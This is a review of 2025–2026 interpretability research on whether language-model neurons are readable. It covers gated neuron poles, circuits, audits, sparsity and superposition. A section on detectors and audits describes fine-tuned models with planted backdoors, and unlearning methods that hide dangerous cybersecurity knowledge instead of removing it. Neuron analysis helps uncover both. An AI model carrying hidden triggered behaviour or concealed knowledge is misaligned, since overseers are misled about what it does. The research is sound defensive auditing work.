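In the one-layer model that Bricken's team studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests sent to websites and Korean text. In the SoLU study, however, about 35% of ordinary neurons passed the quick test, so the results depended heavily on the test.

Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, list three reasons researchers moved away from neurons. A single neuron often responded to unrelated inputs. The way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, which made it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, appeared to involve many neurons at once.

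Some of the early evidence was more encouraging. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used probes to look for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to a single high-level feature of the context. In the early layers, the models represented many features in superposition, through combinations of a few neurons.

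### The two poles of a gated neuron

Many current language models use a type of MLP neuron called SwiGLU, which computes two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$ and multiplies them after transforming one of them:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The first sum, $g \cdot x$, is the gate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers close to zero, so the neuron is usually strongly active only when its gate is positive, or open. The second sum, $u \cdot x$, then determines the sign of the activation:

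| Gate | Second sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed output vector. Strong positive and strong negative activations therefore push the stream in opposite directions, and they can occur on different kinds of text. Researchers call these two sides the neuron's poles and interpret them separately. Examining the strongest activations together, regardless of sign, can make a neuron with two clear poles look incoherent.

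Counting each pole separately makes neurons look less polysemantic partly by definition, since a neuron with a different job at each pole has two jobs. This is still reasonable, because the sign of the activation shows which pole is active. But the percentage of poles with one job can differ from the percentage of neurons with one job at each pole. If 90% of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole.

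### Circuits made of neurons

The Transluce study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, came first, in November 2025. Arora, Wu and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to an output, then tested the most important neurons by intervening on them. In a standard test of subject-verb agreement, in which a model must continue a phrase such as "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. The researchers concluded that such circuits are as sparse in neurons as they are in SAE latents.

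They also studied prompts that name a city and ask for the capital of its state, like the Dallas prompt that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Small groups of neurons carried out recognisable steps, such as going from the city to the state, and the researchers could change the answer by steering those neurons. Anthropic had used a transcoder with 30 million latents to find similar steps. Neurons are part of the model, so a circuit built from them has no reconstruction error and needs no second network.

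However, a small circuit of neurons doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. If every prompt in a test is about cats, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars will look like a cat neuron. The study is good evidence that researchers can trace particular behaviours through neurons, but they also need to test those neurons on other text.

### Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90% of the model's neuron poles had a single main job, though many of these also had minor, related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and the team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

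These numbers depend on how far into the weak activations the auditor looks. One neuron responds most strongly to text about Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says weak activations mostly add related things. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

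Automated tools can also make a neuron look more confusing than it is. One reported that the *Titanic* neuron had unrelated functions, but the neuron often activated when the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this pattern because it analyzed only the preceding text.

The correction seems right, but it also shows how the estimate could become too generous. If researchers re-examine only the apparent failures, the percentage can rise but not fall. As a control, they could create fake neurons by combining the strongest examples from two unrelated real neurons, then give them to the same judge without saying which were fake. If the judge found one main job in most of the fakes, the 90% figure would be very weak evidence that real neurons have one.

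The figures of 1.7% and 90% come from different tests, so the change between them does not measure how much neurons have improved. The OpenAI project depended on how well the language models of 2023 could explain a neuron, while the new audit used better tools to count the functions of each pole in a different model. Cammarata cares less about the score than about why things share a neuron, which he attributes to recursive generalisation.

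### Removing the weakest activations

Goodfire published more detailed evidence in November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers consist of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, which means the geometric average of the correct tokens' probabilities would fall by about 6%.

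The result shows that most neurons contribute little most of the time, not that the model could do without 92% of them. The strongest activations belong to different neurons on different tokens, so a neuron that researchers can remove on one token may be essential on the next. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

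That is the best answer so far to the old objection that a neuron can seem to have a clear meaning when it activates strongly but also activate weakly on unrelated text. If those weak activations hardly affect the output, an explanation can leave them out without losing much.

But a small rise in average loss can hide larger damage to particular abilities. If a dangerous behaviour is rare, for example, removing the activations behind it would barely change the loss on ordinary text. Strength alone may also be a poor guide to which activations matter. The last row of the table above shows a "double-negative" activation, which is weakly positive because the gate and the second sum are both negative. Tigges and colleagues devote a section to restoring reasoning with these activations, which suggests that removing them did some harm.

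### Modes instead of themes

Tigges and colleagues looked at a neuron's connections to find out how many functions it has. They traced which earlier neurons drove its activation in different contexts and which later neurons used its output, then grouped contexts with similar connections into what they call modes. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

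Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had only a few important modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

This approach is less open to wishful thinking than looking for a common theme. An imaginative reader could probably invent a link between Colorado and tornadoes, but that wouldn't give the two modes the same connections. Researchers still have to judge how different two sets of connections must be to count as separate modes.

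### Predicting a neuron from its description

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of text where the neuron was strongly active. Putting the predicted activations back into the model repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that the test could restore.
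- A language model used the description to write new text. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 on some text and at most 0.08 of that increase can be reversed, a score of 73% on the second test means that the predicted activations reversed about 0.058.

The 95% result comes from an easy test, because the alternative is random text. A description such as "places in Colorado" would distinguish most passages about Denver from a recipe or a football report, even if the neuron responded only to ski resorts. Passages about Utah ski resorts or Colorado tax laws would be a much harder test.

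The other two tests are more convincing because a vague description is less likely to pass them. The 73% result is particularly useful because it measures whether a description captures the part of the neuron's behaviour that affects the model. Predicting when a unit is active doesn't show that the unit matters, since descriptions of SAE latents from randomly weighted networks can also score well. But the 73% result applies only where the neuron is strongly active, so it doesn't show how well the descriptions work elsewhere.

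### What a neuron writes

Most studies have described neurons by the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. They interpreted the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which finds the words that a direction makes the model more likely to produce.

One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention "John".

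This neuron's gate is open only for negative activations, so it adds the opposite of its output vector to the residual stream. A researcher who read the output vector without checking the sign of the activation would get the neuron's effect backwards.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes it easier to compare neurons in different layers.

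Facts did turn out to be spread across neurons. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Researchers may therefore be able to work out from the neurons how a model recalls a fact, even though no single neuron stores it.

The 1% figure measures something narrower than whether neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that writes "John" in two unrelated contexts counts as clean by this measure, which is reasonable for studying how the neuron affects the output. Editing the model requires more care, because removing the neuron to change what the model has learned about password cracking could also affect what it has learned about the Gospels. The J-lens could also miss a second concept that takes several words to express.

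### Detectors, steering and audits

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by their most strongly activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. Neither method used labelled examples.

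The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind similarly found that SAE latents performed worse than ordinary linear probes. But neurons are already part of the model, whereas an SAE has to be trained, so neurons are a more attractive option when there are no labelled examples.

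Neurons did better at steering, where adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This fits the idea that a neuron is already a kind of steering vector, which the model applies only in some contexts.

Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models. The fine-tuned models had planted problems, such as backdoors, which are behaviours that only appear after a particular trigger. The neurons that had changed helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Such comparisons need access to the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

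In another case study, they examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. This is perhaps their most practically important finding, because a developer who judged only by the model's answers could think the knowledge was gone.

### Larger models need more neurons

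Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reports how many neurons must be kept per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from roughly 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed still rose a great deal:

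| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Nobody could read 286,000 neurons to explain one token. This result is consistent with the Transluce circuits of about 100 neurons, because those circuits had to account for one behaviour, while the larger ones have to preserve nearly everything that affects the model's prediction. Circuits this large make a complete explanation of a large model look very distant, even if every neuron in it is readable.

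Part of the increase may come from how the group set its limit. Larger models usually have lower losses, so 2.9% of the loss is a smaller absolute amount for them. If a model had a loss of 3, its loss could rise by 0.087, compared with 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2. This is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase, but a test with the same absolute limit for every model would show how much it contributes.

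inneratom-ai also questions the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it processes every token. With this shared expert included, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the limit.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, any neuron in that expert will appear to respond to code, even if it would respond to many unrelated things in other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the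 router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

Despite its title, the study doesn't test whether neurons have one main function. Each neuron could have a single clear function even if a model needed 286,000 of them per token. The group plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

### Ordinary text and unusual text

Another objection is that the results may depend on the text researchers used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people want interpretability partly to predict what models will do in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents might fail there. The post suggests several harder tests:

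- puzzles with random rules that the model has to learn from the prompt
- nonsense text made of random words
- tokens known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The random puzzles would be especially informative because the model has to work out a new rule from the prompt and represent something that did not exist during training. A neuron for Colorado has a stable subject, but neurons in these puzzles might take on temporary roles that a fixed description couldn't cover.

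testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Many neuron descriptions might fail this. If a prompt mentions Denver, a reader already expects the model to write about Colorado and learns little from an active Colorado neuron. The neurons would be more useful if they revealed something that the prompt doesn't, as they did in the audits of fine-tuned models.

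### How other researchers reacted

Cammarata's essay had a more enthusiastic reception than work on interpretability usually does. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. The report also quotes or paraphrases three critics.

In October, before Goodfire published its detailed results, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The results address part of his complaint by providing measurements that support the hunch about readable neurons. They do less to address the underlying problems, because knowing what neurons respond to doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine.

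Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. It is unclear how anyone would measure that percentage, but he is right that describing a model's parts falls short of understanding the model.

Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much, which fits his team's preference for judging methods by what they let people do. By that standard, the strongest evidence for neurons so far is probably Shone and Dunlap's work on steering and audits, not the percentage of neurons with one function. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata agrees some people have taken his claims too far, and that he doesn't think readable neurons are a full solution.

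### Superposition in the residual stream

The superposition hypothesis may still be right even if neurons are mostly readable. Linda Linsefors (2026), who has studied toy models of computation in superposition, argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition happens in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Her claim covers well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with plenty of spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

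She gives four reasons:

1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
3. A model could correct the errors, but this probably wouldn't be worth the cost.
4. VPD, which splits a model's weights into subcomponents, found fewer subcomponents in use in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

A rough calculation supports the second reason. A model with 50 MLP layers of 10,000 neurons each and a residual stream of 4,000 dimensions has 500,000 neurons writing to the same stream. That is 125 output vectors per dimension, so most of them have to overlap with others. A single MLP layer has only 2.5 neurons per dimension of the stream.

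The first and third reasons fit what researchers have found in toy models, where it is much easier to store features in superposition than to compute with them. A neuron's threshold can remove a little interference from the stream. If the neurons also mixed unrelated features, their outputs would add new interference for later layers. Extra neurons could remove it, but superposition is only worthwhile if it saves neurons. The evidence from VPD is weaker, because it comes from one small model and the method finds different subcomponents when researchers rerun it.

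Linsefors also discusses how a model could store more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that it could use a combination of neurons for each fact, with each neuron contributing something simple such as "John". There are about eight trillion ways to choose 5 neurons from 1,000, so the model wouldn't need a separate neuron for each fact. Whether this counts as superposition is partly a matter of definition, but the neurons involved can all be readable.

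Her proposal reconciles much of the evidence. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons and superposition are separate things. Readable neurons in the MLP layers therefore don't rule out superposition in the residual stream, which is where the evidence for superposition in real language models mainly comes from. Because the stream has no special axes, researchers who study it will still need something like an SAE or the J-lens.

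Two results don't fit this pattern. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported superposition among neurons in early layers, and the one-layer model handled Arabic script separately from other languages, though none of its 512 neurons was devoted to Arabic. Perhaps neurons mix features in small models and early layers but mostly don't in the middle and later layers of large models. Researchers could test this by applying Goodfire's methods layer by layer to the older models.

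Even if Linsefors is right, superposition in the residual stream would make circuits of readable neurons harder to understand. Neurons in different layers connect mostly through the stream, so superposition there would make many of their connections accidental, like the interference weights that Anthropic measured. A researcher who knew exactly what two neurons do would still have to work out whether the connection between them matters.
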